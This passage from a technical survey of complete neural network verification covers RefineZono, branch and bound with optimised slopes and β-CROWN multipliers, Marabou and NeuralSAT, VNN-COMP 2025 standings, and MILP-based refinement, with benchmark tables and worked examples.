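| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 476 | 91 | 233 (29.1%) |
| Malware detector | 100 | 458 | 21 | 21 (4.2%) |
| Malware detector | 210 | 437 | 22 | 41 (8.2%) |
| Malware detector | 400 | 297 | 27 | 176 (35.2%) |
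| Steering, convolutional | 10,276 | 80 | 82 | 58 (26.4%) |

(For the convolutional MNIST network, the paper's summary table has the numbers of proved and refuted instances the wrong way round. Its detailed results give the figures shown here.)

Neurify settled all the ACAS Xu instances, including property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. It took 564 seconds for that one.

For the convolutional MNIST network, the paper also reports how many instances the fast analysis leaves undecided without any splitting. Each row covers the same 100 images. The ε values are apparently on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files.

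| ε | Open after the fast analysis | Open after refinement | Proved in total | Refuted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Refinement is most useful for proofs at ε = 5, where it reduces the open instances from 58 to 12. At ε = 10, the bounds are so loose that an hour of splitting rarely helps. The number of open instances falls again for larger ε, but only because counterexamples become common enough for Neurify to find them. Neurify proved none of the images robust at ε = 15 or 25.

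Neurify found counterexamples on some instances where a well-known gradient-based attack failed. On 60 instances that Neurify had refuted, all from the fully connected MNIST networks, the attack succeeded on only 47% with 20 random starting points.

### RefineZono as a complete verifier

Tjeng and colleagues had suggested adding a bounding method between interval arithmetic and linear programming. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono, which uses DeepZ's zonotopes for this step. RefineZono has a complete mode for small networks and an incomplete mode for larger ones.

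RefineZono's complete mode follows the two-stage procedure closely. It runs DeepZ on the whole network and keeps the bounds for every neuron. If DeepZ proves the property, RefineZono stops. If not, it uses the bounds to write the instance as a MILP and passes the MILP to Gurobi.

The main test used a small fully connected MNIST network (3×50 in the paper) and the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images. The researchers chose ε = 0.03 because DeepZ alone proved less than 40% of the images robust at that value. The complete run proved 85%, so more than half of the proofs came from the MILP solver. If every run finished, the remaining 15% have counterexamples.

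They repeated the test with two other ways of computing the bounds:

| Source of the bounds | Proved | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 85% | 28 s |
| Linear programming | 85% | 35 s |
| Interval arithmetic | 85% | 123 s |

All three versions give the same answers, as complete verifiers should, but the run with interval bounds takes more than four times as long as the run with DeepZ. DeepZ's advantage over linear programming is much smaller. All three versions call the MILP solver only when their first analysis fails, so the experiment compares first stages and does not measure how much time a first stage saves over sending every image straight to the solver. The interval and linear programming versions stand in for Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, which mixes the two methods within a single run.

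For ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, Singh and colleagues divided the input region of property 9 into 6,300 smaller regions and verified each separately. The whole proof took 227 seconds, while Neurify took 921 seconds and Reluplex more than a day. The three times come from different machines.

### RefineZono layer by layer

On larger networks, solving the MILP for the whole network takes too long. RefineZono's incomplete mode therefore uses solvers during the analysis, to tighten the bounds of individual neurons before the approximation error spreads to later layers.

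The paper's example has two inputs between 0 and 1. The first layer computes s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the second computes s − r + 1 and s − r − 1. DeepZ allows negative values in its approximation of r, so it finds the ranges [0.5, 3] and [−1.5, 1] for the two sums. RefineZono then solves a MILP for the network up to this point and gets the exact ranges, [1, 3] and [−1, 1]. The second sum enters an unstable ReLU, where the narrower range reduces the area of DeepZ's parallelogram from 1.5 to 1.

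RefineZono uses a linear program instead of a MILP in the last layer because the problem has grown. It finds that the first output is at least 3.25 and the second is at most 3, so the network always chooses the first label. Without these corrections, DeepZ gives bounds of 1.65 and 3.6, which are too loose to prove this.

In general, the exact bounds for a layer of p neurons require 2p optimisation problems, a minimum and a maximum for each neuron. Every additional layer makes these problems larger, so RefineZono applies three levels of effort:

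- MILP for early layers
- linear programming with Planet's triangle relaxation for later layers
- plain zonotopes for any layers after that

It also limits the time for each MILP. A MILP solver that stops early can still return a valid bound, as Tjeng and colleagues had pointed out. The bound may be loose, but the analysis remains sound.

RefineZono ignores neurons that are certain to be inactive. It ranks the others by the width of their range and by the total size of their outgoing weights, and gives the most solver time to those that rank high on both. When Singh and colleagues reversed the ranking on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the running time hardly changed and RefineZono verified only two fewer images, so the ranking helps but does not explain most of the gain. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) also addresses which neurons to treat exactly.

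The evaluation covered ten networks on which the complete mode was impractical. The percentages are out of the correctly classified images among the first 100 test images, and the times are averages per image.

| Network | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×100, trained with DiffAI | 0.07 | 38%, 0.6 s | 53%, 0.3 s | 53%, 381 s |
| MNIST, 6×100 | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
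| MNIST, 9×100 | 0.02 | 28%, 1.0 s | 44%, 0.3 s | 59%, 246 s |
| MNIST, 6×200 | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 s | 32%, 0.5 s | 39%, 567 s |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 units | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6.0 s | 21%, 748 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units, DiffAI | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,500 units, DiffAI | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s |
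| CIFAR-10, 6×100 | 0.0012 | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 units, DiffAI | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 s | 21%, 20 s | 21%, 550 s |

RefineZono proved more cases than DeepZ on nine networks and more than DeepPoly on six. Its largest gain over DeepPoly was 20 percentage points, on the 6×100 MNIST network. On the other four networks, it proved the same percentage as DeepPoly but took much longer. On one of them, DeepPoly needed 0.3 seconds per image and RefineZono more than six minutes. Part of the solvers' work therefore only made up for zonotope bounds that were weaker than DeepPoly's, and Singh and colleagues expected better results from refining DeepPoly's bounds instead.

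A larger network can take less time to analyze. The convolutional network with 34,688 units took about a quarter as long as the one with 3,604, even though its ε was larger, because DiffAI training had left it with few neurons that needed refinement, and these were easier for the solver. On the 9×200 network, RefineZono's whole analysis took 14 minutes per image, while computing bounds for all neurons by linear programming alone took more than 20.

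### Unproved images that are not robust

As in DeepPoly's own evaluation, some of the unproved images in the last table have counterexamples, and RefineZono's incomplete mode does not separate them from the rest.

Later results allow a rough estimate for three of the networks. The documentation of ETH Zurich's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, a toolbox that contains DeepZ, DeepPoly and RefineZono, lists an upper limit on how many of the first 1,000 images are robust and the number that PRIMA proved robust. The table converts both to percentages of correctly classified images.

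| MNIST network | ε | RefineZono proved | PRIMA proved | At most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 39% | 71% | 93% |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 38% | 66% | 96% |
| Convolutional, 3,604 units | 0.12 | 21% | 61% | 76% |

RefineZono's column covers only the first 100 images, so the comparison is approximate. On the convolutional network, about 24% of the images are not robust, but RefineZono left 79% unproved. Most of its failures there were not due to counterexamples, since PRIMA later proved about 40 percentage points more. On the two fully connected networks, 7% and 4% of all images have known counterexamples, which are at most a small part of the unproved images that anyone has classified. Another 22% and 30% remained undecided even after PRIMA.

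ERAN also offers a complete mode with either DeepZ or DeepPoly as the first stage, but users have to switch it on. When a proof fails, the toolbox searches for a counterexample whether or not complete mode is on, and reports "verified unsafe" if it finds one and "failed" otherwise. ETH Zurich reports that complete verification of ACAS Xu property 1 took an average of 15.5 seconds per network across all 45 networks, or about 12 minutes in total. Reluplex had taken almost 110 hours on the 41 networks it finished.

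## 2020 to 2026: bound propagation inside the complete search

Most combined verifiers of 2018 and 2019 ran a fast analysis once and passed its bounds to a separate solver. Those bounds describe the whole input region and do not tighten as the solver fixes phases. Recomputing them with linear programs for every subproblem takes too long. From 2020 on, several verifiers instead reran the fast analysis on every subproblem, combining the two tools in one loop. Verifiers of this kind have won the annual competition since 2021.

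### The branch-and-bound loop

Bunel and colleagues had already supplied the framework when they showed that Reluplex and Planet are both forms of branch and bound. In their general version, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. At first the list contains only the original problem. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and split it, either by fixing the phase of a ReLU or by dividing the range of an input.
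2. Compute a lower bound on the smallest margin in each part. If the bound is positive, discard the part, because it contains no counterexample.
3. Look for an input in the part with a margin of zero or less. Any such input is a counterexample and ends the search.
4. Put the undecided parts back on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. Verifiers differ in which subproblem they take next, how they split it and how they compute the bound. In Reluplex, repeatedly repairing broken ReLUs serves as step 3. The first stage of a two-stage procedure amounts to step 2 applied to the original problem before any split.

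The framework makes it easy to replace one part and keep the rest. Bunel and colleagues used this to design BaBSR, a splitting rule for image classifiers. BaBSR scores each unstable ReLU by estimating how much splitting it would raise the lower bound, then splits the ReLU with the highest score. But it still had to solve a linear program for every subproblem.

### Optimised slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced nearly all of the linear programs with bound propagation of the DeepPoly and CROWN kind. Bound propagation gives looser bounds, so the verifier tightens them by adjusting the slope α of each unstable ReLU's lower line y ≥ αx, which DeepPoly fixes in advance. It computes how the final bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. Any slopes from 0 to 1 give a valid bound, so the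 verifier can stop at any point.

A network with one input x between −2 and 2 shows the effect. It has two hidden units, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), and its output is y = p − q. The true output is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose the property is that y is always greater than −0.25. The input of q lies between −3 and 1, so the top of its triangle is q ≤ ¼(x + 2). With p ≥ αx, this gives

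y ≥ αx − ¼(x + 2) = (α − ¼)x − ½.

DeepPoly's rule sets α to 0 here, which gives a lower bound of −1, at x = 2. Setting α to 1 gives −2, at x = −2. The best choice is α = ¼, which makes x cancel and gives −½. This matches the bound from the linear program with the full triangles, but is still too low to prove the property.

In deeper networks, optimised slopes can give tighter bounds than a linear program. The triangles in a linear program depend on each neuron's bounds l and u, which must stay fixed while the solver runs to keep the constraints linear. Bound propagation computes l and u with the same kind of slopes, so adjusting the slopes in early layers also shrinks the triangles in later ones. Xu and colleagues report that optimising the slopes takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program.

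### Why splitting alone does not make it complete

Since −½ leaves the example undecided, the verifier has to split. If it splits on p and then on q, both ReLUs become linear, so no slopes remain to optimise, and each combination of phases gives a simple formula for y.

| p | q | Output | Lower bound from propagation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x − (x − 1) = 1 | 1 | 1 |
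| active | inactive | x | −2 | 0 |
| inactive | active | 1 − x | −1 | no such input |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third cases stay undecided, and there is nothing left to split. The second case applies only when x is between 0 and 1, but bound propagation still minimises over the whole range from −2 to 2. It uses the phase to replace the ReLU with a line but drops the condition under which that line is correct. The third case is impossible, since x cannot be both negative and at least 1. Splitting on q first would have helped here, because optimised slopes then prove both halves, but a complete verifier cannot depend on happening to choose the right order.

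Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this kind of propagation is incomplete, but becomes complete if a linear program detects every impossible case once no splits remain. A linear program includes the conditions x ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≤ 0 as ordinary constraints. Their verifier runs a linear program only when propagation makes no further progress, in practice when the list reaches 12,000 open subproblems. If the linear program settles a subproblem, the verifier also tries the larger subproblem it came from. Settling the larger subproblem also removes all its other parts from the list.

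### Split constraints through multipliers

β-CROWN removes the need for these linear programs. In the Beta-CROWN paper, Wang and colleagues include the conditions in bound propagation through multipliers, a standard technique from optimisation. Let zⱼ be the weighted sum that enters unit j. If a split makes the unit active, then zⱼ ≥ 0, and subtracting βⱼzⱼ from the margin can only lower it as long as βⱼ is not negative. If a split makes the unit inactive, adding βⱼzⱼ has the same effect. The smallest margin among the inputs that satisfy the splits is therefore at least

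the minimum over all x in X of m(x) − Σ βⱼzⱼ (active units) + Σ βⱼzⱼ (inactive units).

This minimum has no side conditions, so ordinary back-substitution can bound it. As with the slopes, any setting of the multipliers is valid, and the verifier improves them step by step.

In the second case of the example, y = x and the condition on p is x ≥ 0. Subtracting βx gives (1 − β)x, which is 0 for every x when β = 1. The lower bound rises from −2 to 0, and the case is proved. In the impossible third case, the conditions are x ≤ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0. With the same multiplier β for both, the expression becomes

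1 − x + βx − β(x − 1) = 1 − x + β,

which is at least β − 1. This bound grows without limit as β increases, and such growth is how the method recognises an impossible case. The verifier does not have to wait for that, since any β above 0.75 already lifts the bound over −0.25.

Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is complete. If the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with split constraints. If the verifier also optimises the hidden bounds, β-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that linear program. Using separate slopes and multipliers to optimise each hidden neuron's bounds would create too many parameters, so neurons in the same layer share them.

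Splitting the range of an input avoids the problem. Each part is again a non-empty box, and propagation needs no extra conditions. This suits problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu or controllers for physical systems.

### The steps of α,β-CROWN

The tool α,β-CROWN combines these methods. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe its usual sequence:

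1. Run a PGD attack from a large batch of starting points. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Propagate bounds through the network once, without splitting. If they prove the property, stop. Otherwise, keep the bounds on the hidden neurons.
3. Start branch and bound from those bounds. Split a batch of subproblems, bound all the parts together and discard those that are proved, searching the others for counterexamples as well. Continue until no subproblem is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

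Steps 2 and 3 still correspond to the two stages, but both now use the same analysis. The tool can also pass small networks to a mixed-integer solver, along with bounds computed using optimised slopes.

For image classifiers, step 3 splits ReLUs, with BaBSR or with a refinement called filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB takes the few ReLUs that BaBSR ranks highest, computes the bounds that splitting each would give, and picks the best. For control problems, Li and colleagues describe splitting the inputs instead. Propagation has produced a linear lower bound on the margin, with a coefficient aᵢ for each input. The verifier halves the range [lᵢ, uᵢ] of the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), which is the input that changes the bound most over its range. A GPU can process tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once.

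### Many cheap bounds instead of a few exact ones

GPUs are fast at applying the same arithmetic to many numbers in parallel. Bound propagation consists largely of matrix multiplications, as does running the network, so a GPU can process hundreds of subproblems in one batch. Linear programming solvers are hard to run this way. Fast-and-Complete split 200 or 400 subproblems at a time in its experiments.

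Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 instances each and a limit of one hour. In each instance, the verifier checks whether an image can receive one particular wrong label. The table gives the average time and the share of instances that timed out. BaBSR here refers to the original verifier, which uses linear programs.

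| Verifier | Method of bounding | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear programs | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| ERAN | abstract interpretation | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |
| Fast-and-Complete | optimised slopes | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR's splitting rule | slopes and multipliers | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
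| β-CROWN with FSB | slopes and multipliers | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

The figures for the first three verifiers come from earlier publications, which used different machines. BaBSR, Fast-and-Complete and the first version of β-CROWN use essentially the same splitting rule, so their results differ mainly because of the bounds and the hardware. Adding multipliers to optimised slopes cut the average time to about a third on Base and to less than a tenth on Deep. The better splitting rule then halved the time on Base but made little difference on Deep.

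On Base, BaBSR examined about 1,000 subproblems per instance and needed 2.3 seconds for each. β-CROWN with FSB examined about 208,000, or 200 times as many, but needed only 0.6 milliseconds for each, so the total time fell by a factor of 20. The real gain is larger, because more than a third of BaBSR's runs stopped at the time limit.

ERAN, the ETH Zurich toolbox from the previous section, was slower on average than Fast-and-Complete on all three networks, but on Base it left only 5% of the instances unresolved, compared with 17% for Fast-and-Complete. So until β-CROWN, using a separate first stage and solver remained competitive in the number of instances resolved.

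Part of the progress also came from running on GPUs rather than from any particular kind of bound. Xu and colleagues compared Fast-and-Complete with another GPU verifier, which avoids linear programs by decomposing the problem differently. On the hardest Base instances, the two took almost the same time, 634 and 628 seconds. On Deep, Fast-and-Complete took 82 seconds and the other verifier took 230.

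A search this fast is useful even if it stops early, because the lowest bound among the open subproblems is a valid bound for the whole problem. On the convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 units from the earlier comparisons, β-CROWN proved 72.7% of 1,000 images robust, compared with 59.8% for PRIMA. It took an average of 7 seconds per image, and attacks showed that at most 73.2% could be robust. The gap between the proven share and the upper limit can be larger, as on one CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks, where β-CROWN proved 46.5% and the limit was 65%.

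### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Satisfiability-based verifiers also added bound propagation. Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, still searches like an SMT solver and runs on ordinary processors. However, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes a current version that uses simplex and also tightens bounds with DeepPoly.

Marabou also learns from failed branches, through a method called PICID. When a subproblem is impossible, PICID looks for multipliers that combine its constraints into an obvious contradiction. In the example above, adding −x ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0 gives −1 ≥ 0. Marabou records only the splits with non-zero multipliers in its conflict clause, because the others did not contribute to the contradiction. The same multipliers make β-CROWN's bound grow without limit.

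Like Planet, NeuralSAT combines a SAT solver that learns conflict clauses with a second component that checks the chosen phases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes this component as a solver that over-approximates the network. NeuralSAT runs on a GPU, calls Gurobi for linear programs, and needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

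Ideas have also moved in the opposite direction. α,β-CROWN now learns from impossible branches through a method called BICCOS, which writes each conflict as a linear inequality. Let r be a variable for the phase of a unit, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. For the impossible case "p inactive, q active", the inequality is

r_q − r_p ≤ 0.

It rules out r_q = 1 with r_p = 0. It also restricts the relaxation in subproblems where neither unit's phase is fixed and both variables can take fractional values. A conflict clause in a SAT solver, by contrast, has an effect only after the search has fixed phases.

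### Tools that go from coarse to exact

Some verifiers keep explicit stages. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, represent sets of values as star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set expresses each neuron in terms of shared unknowns, but it can also hold linear constraints on those unknowns, so it can record a condition such as x ≥ 0 after a split. Splitting a star set at every unstable ReLU gives the exact set of outputs, although the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

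According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV adapted its approach to each benchmark in 2025 but generally followed this order:

1. Run the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and look for a counterexample.
2. Compute a coarse over-approximation with relaxed star sets.
3. If that fails, compute a tighter one, using zonotopes first to find ReLUs that need no further work.
4. If that fails too, compute the exact set where possible.

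For networks too large for this, NNV also has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. nnenum likewise uses several levels of abstraction without giving up completeness. It first used zonotopes alongside star sets and later added preliminary support for bounds like DeepPoly's.

In these tools, each stage repeats the analysis with a more precise description, whereas α,β-CROWN keeps the description and divides the problem. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, combines elements of both approaches. Its descriptions include intervals, zonotopes, zonotopes with added inequalities and a version of DeepPoly (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). PyRAT can combine these with branch and bound, splitting inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. It also has a mode that accounts for rounding by rounding each operation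 in the more pessimistic direction, but this mode runs only on CPUs and slows the analysis.

### Which designs prevail

In VNN-COMP 2025, the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and the others received a proportional share. The main track had 16 benchmarks, so the maximum total score was 1,600.

| Place | Tool | Method | Machine | Benchmarks entered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
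| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch and bound | GPU | 16 | 1,566.9 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | clause learning with over-approximation | GPU | 16 | 1,430.2 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes with branch and bound | CPU | 15 | 1,228.4 |
| 4 | CORA | zonotopes, splitting inputs and neurons | GPU | 14 | 987.2 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, coarse to exact | GPU, used by one method only | 15 | 796.4 |
| 6 | nnenum | star sets, several levels | CPU | 11 | 740.3 |
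| 7 | SobolBox | sampling and local search | CPU | 9 | 593.3 |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound on GPUs. The tool with the longest record in support of this is α,β-CROWN, which won every competition from 2021 to 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues, and won again in 2025. When the organisers rescored the 2025 results with a small tolerance for rounding errors in counterexamples, it reached the full 1,600 points, meaning no tool beat it on any benchmark in the main track.

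The placings reflect the search more than the hardware. PyRAT came third on a machine without a GPU, ahead of CORA, which uses a GPU to process its zonotopes in batches. All of the top four split the problem into parts and repeat a fast analysis on each.

Tools also benefit from entering more benchmarks. A tool receives no points for a benchmark it does not enter, so nnenum, which handles only ReLU networks, missed up to 500 points. On the benchmarks it did enter, it averaged 67 points, compared with 53 for NNV, and it overtook NNV when the organisers applied the tolerance. SobolBox is not strictly a verifier, because it reports "no counterexample" based on a search, not a proof. Marabou did not take part. Ladner and colleagues describe the next edition, held in Lisbon in 2026, in which the organisers again ran all the tools on standard hardware.

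### Getting more out of each split

Because these bounds take so little compute, recent work has turned to reducing the number of subproblems. In 2025, α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints to remove parts of the region that cannot contain a counterexample and to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons.

The network with output p − q shows why this helps. The split that makes p active adds the condition x ≥ 0, which shrinks the input range from [−2, 2] to [0, 2]. The input range of q then shrinks from [−3, 1] to [−1, 1], and the upper edge of its triangle becomes q ≤ ½x. This gives y = x − q ≥ ½x ≥ 0, which proves the case without splitting q. If p is inactive, x ≤ 0, so q is also inactive and y = 0. The search now needs two subproblems instead of four. β-CROWN can find the same narrower range for q, but it has to optimise multipliers for that neuron's own bounds.

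The α,β-CROWN team reports cutting both problem size and running time by more than 50% on the demanding task of verifying neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a controlled system, and if that number always decreases, the system is stable.

Davis and Wu take a different route and collect facts about phases before the search begins. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU first to one phase and then to the other, and runs a short round of bound tightening each time. Three kinds of information can result:

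- If one phase leads to a contradiction, the unit must have the other phase everywhere in the region.
- If one phase forces another unit into a particular phase, the method records an implication. In the example, "q active" implies "p active".
- Every input belongs to one of the two phases, so the wider of the two sets of bounds on any other neuron, taken end by end, is valid for the whole region. It can still be tighter than the original bounds.

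The verifier then uses these lemmas throughout the search. Before it computes any bounds for a subproblem, a SAT solver checks whether the chosen phases contradict the recorded implications, which takes almost no time. The implications also shorten conflicts from PICID and BICCOS. If "q active" implies "p active", the verifier can drop "p active" from any conflict that contains both. When a conflict shrinks to a single phase, it gives a new fact about the whole region, and the verifier can repeat the probing with that fact. An earlier method used similar probes mainly to choose the next split.

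Davis and Wu added the lemmas to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN and compared the results with those of the latest version of each solver. The time limit per instance was 20 minutes for Marabou and between 200 and 360 seconds for α,β-CROWN. SafeNLP consists of sentence classifiers, and the last four benchmarks are image classifiers.

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
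| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 91 → 92 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 8 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 88 → 90 | 94 → 94 | 18 → 16 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 95 → 97 | 70 → 70 | 35 → 33 |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 → 135 | 43 → 43 | 26 → 22 |

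Marabou gained the most, with 34% more proofs on MNIST, even though probing took 19% of the running time there. On SafeNLP it found 21 fewer counterexamples, which Davis and Wu attribute to a change in the search order. α,β-CROWN avoided this loss because its initial attack found every counterexample in the table before branch and bound began.

The improvement for α,β-CROWN was small, perhaps partly because most of the subproblems that the lemmas avoided would have taken very little time on a GPU. In the CNN-B-Adv row, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time for a proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

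## 2021 to 2026: mixed-integer programming after branch and bound

Branch and bound with fast bounds resolves many instances within seconds, but on some small networks, running it longer resolves almost no more. From 2021 on, several groups began using MILP solvers again to help resolve the remaining instances.

### Why more time barely helps

If a proof requires the verifier to split on d units along every path of its search, the search ends in 2ᵈ subproblems. The number of subproblems a verifier can process grows only in proportion to its running time. Raising the time limit from 10 seconds to 2,000, a factor of 200, therefore lets it split on fewer than eight additional units per path.

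Liao, Genest and colleagues measured the effect in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025). They ran α,β-CROWN on seven networks, using the first 100 test images for each. The last three columns show the percentage of these images left unresolved under each time limit.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Classified correctly | At most robust | 10 s | 30 s | 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
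| MNIST 5×100 | 500 | 0.026 | 99% | 90% | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| MNIST 5×200 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 99% | 96% | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 800 | 0.026 | 97% | 86% | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 1,600 | 0.015 | 97% | 91% | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 100% | 94% | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 2/255 | 78% | 62% | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 residual | 107,496 | 8/255 | 29% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

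(5×100 means five hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The kPoly comparison listed the first four networks with one layer more, because it counted the output layer.)

On the 5×100 network, raising the time limit from the shortest setting to the longest resolved only seven more images and increased the average time from 7 to 1,026 seconds. The residual network has more than 200 times as many ReLUs, yet α,β-CROWN resolved every image on it, taking 2 seconds on average.

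### Networks trained without regard to verification

The difference comes from training. The residual network was trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which rewards tight bounds, and this reduced its accuracy to 29%. The other six networks are called verification-agnostic because their training took no account of how a verifier would later bound them. They include CNN-B-Adv, which was trained on attacks. Such training makes a network more robust but does not aim to make the robustness easy to prove.

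Retraining a network for verification is not always possible. The people who verify it may not have the training data, or the development process may not allow retraining. Liao and colleagues also point to properties that cover far more than the neighbourhood of one image, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change anywhere. Almost every ReLU is unstable over such a wide region, however the network was trained.

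### Refined β-CROWN

Wang and colleagues had already used a MILP solver on the four smallest of these networks in 2021. To save time, β-CROWN usually computes the bounds on hidden neurons once, before the first split. After that, it updates the bounds only for the neurons it splits, so loose initial bounds make the triangle relaxations too large in every subproblem.

For the small networks, they therefore spent 80% of the time budget tightening some of these bounds with Gurobi on 16 processor threads. They spent the remaining time on β-CROWN's branch and bound. Liao and colleagues call this combination refined β-CROWN.

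The original evaluation covered 1,000 images per network. The table gives the share of all images that each method left unresolved, which is the highest share that could be robust minus the share the method proved robust.

| MNIST network | DeepPoly | PRIMA | Refined β-CROWN | Average time, refined β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 68.2% | 33.2% | 14.3% | 102 s |
| 5×200 | 60.9% | 21.1% | 12.7% | 86 s |
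| 8×100 | 63.8% | 39.2% | 20.0% | 103 s |
| 8×200 | 65.2% | 28.7% | 17.6% | 95 s |

Wang and colleagues mention the technique only in notes to their tables and experimental setup, and say that MILP does not scale beyond very small networks of this kind. Liao and colleagues could not run it on 6×500 or CNN-B-Adv.

### Cutting planes alongside the search

A MILP solver can also run at the same time as branch and bound. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that leading verifiers timed out on some instances that a general MILP solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. They attribute this to cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every exact solution satisfies but some solutions with fractional binary variables do not. A cutting plane can link neurons in any layers, so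 it tightens the relaxation in ways that triangle relaxations of individual neurons cannot.

The verifier GCP-CROWN runs the solver CPLEX on the CPU with branching switched off, so that it only generates cuts. Meanwhile, β-CROWN splits ReLUs on the GPU and adds each new cut to its bound computation with another multiplier. The cuts hold for the whole input region and therefore for every subproblem.

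On the Base network from the previous section, GCP-CROWN averaged about 2,600 subproblems and 4 seconds per instance, compared with β-CROWN's 208,000 and 118 seconds. It resolved all 300 instances on Base, Wide and Deep. A MILP solver alone, with bounds from optimised slopes, examined about 8,500 subproblems on Base but took 336 seconds.

The benefit depends on the solver producing useful cuts in time. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, the 2025 paper on BICCOS, compares GCP-CROWN with β-CROWN on image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters. It reports 119 proofs for each method on CIFAR-100, and 134 for GCP-CROWN and 135 for β-CROWN on TinyImageNet.

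### Many small problems instead of one large one

Liao and colleagues returned to MILP as a separate stage. Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 seconds on 6×500 and CNN-B-Adv. It then passes the unresolved images to a method called partial MILP, which works through the network one layer at a time:

1. For a neuron in the current layer, choose a small number K of unstable ReLUs in earlier layers.
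2. Write a MILP for the network up to that neuron. Give each of the K ReLUs a binary variable, which makes it exact, and use the triangle relaxation for all the others.
3. Let Gurobi find the smallest and largest value of the neuron, and keep them as its bounds.
4. When the layer is finished, use its bounds to build the problems for the next one.

Gurobi can process the neurons within a layer in parallel, and at the output it bounds the margins.

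For a network with N neurons, partial MILP solves on the order of N problems, each with at most 2ᴷ combinations of phases, compared with up to 2ᴺ for a single exact problem. RefineZono also worked layer by layer, but it used full MILPs in the early layers and stopped them at a time limit, whereas partial MILP limits the number of binary variables.

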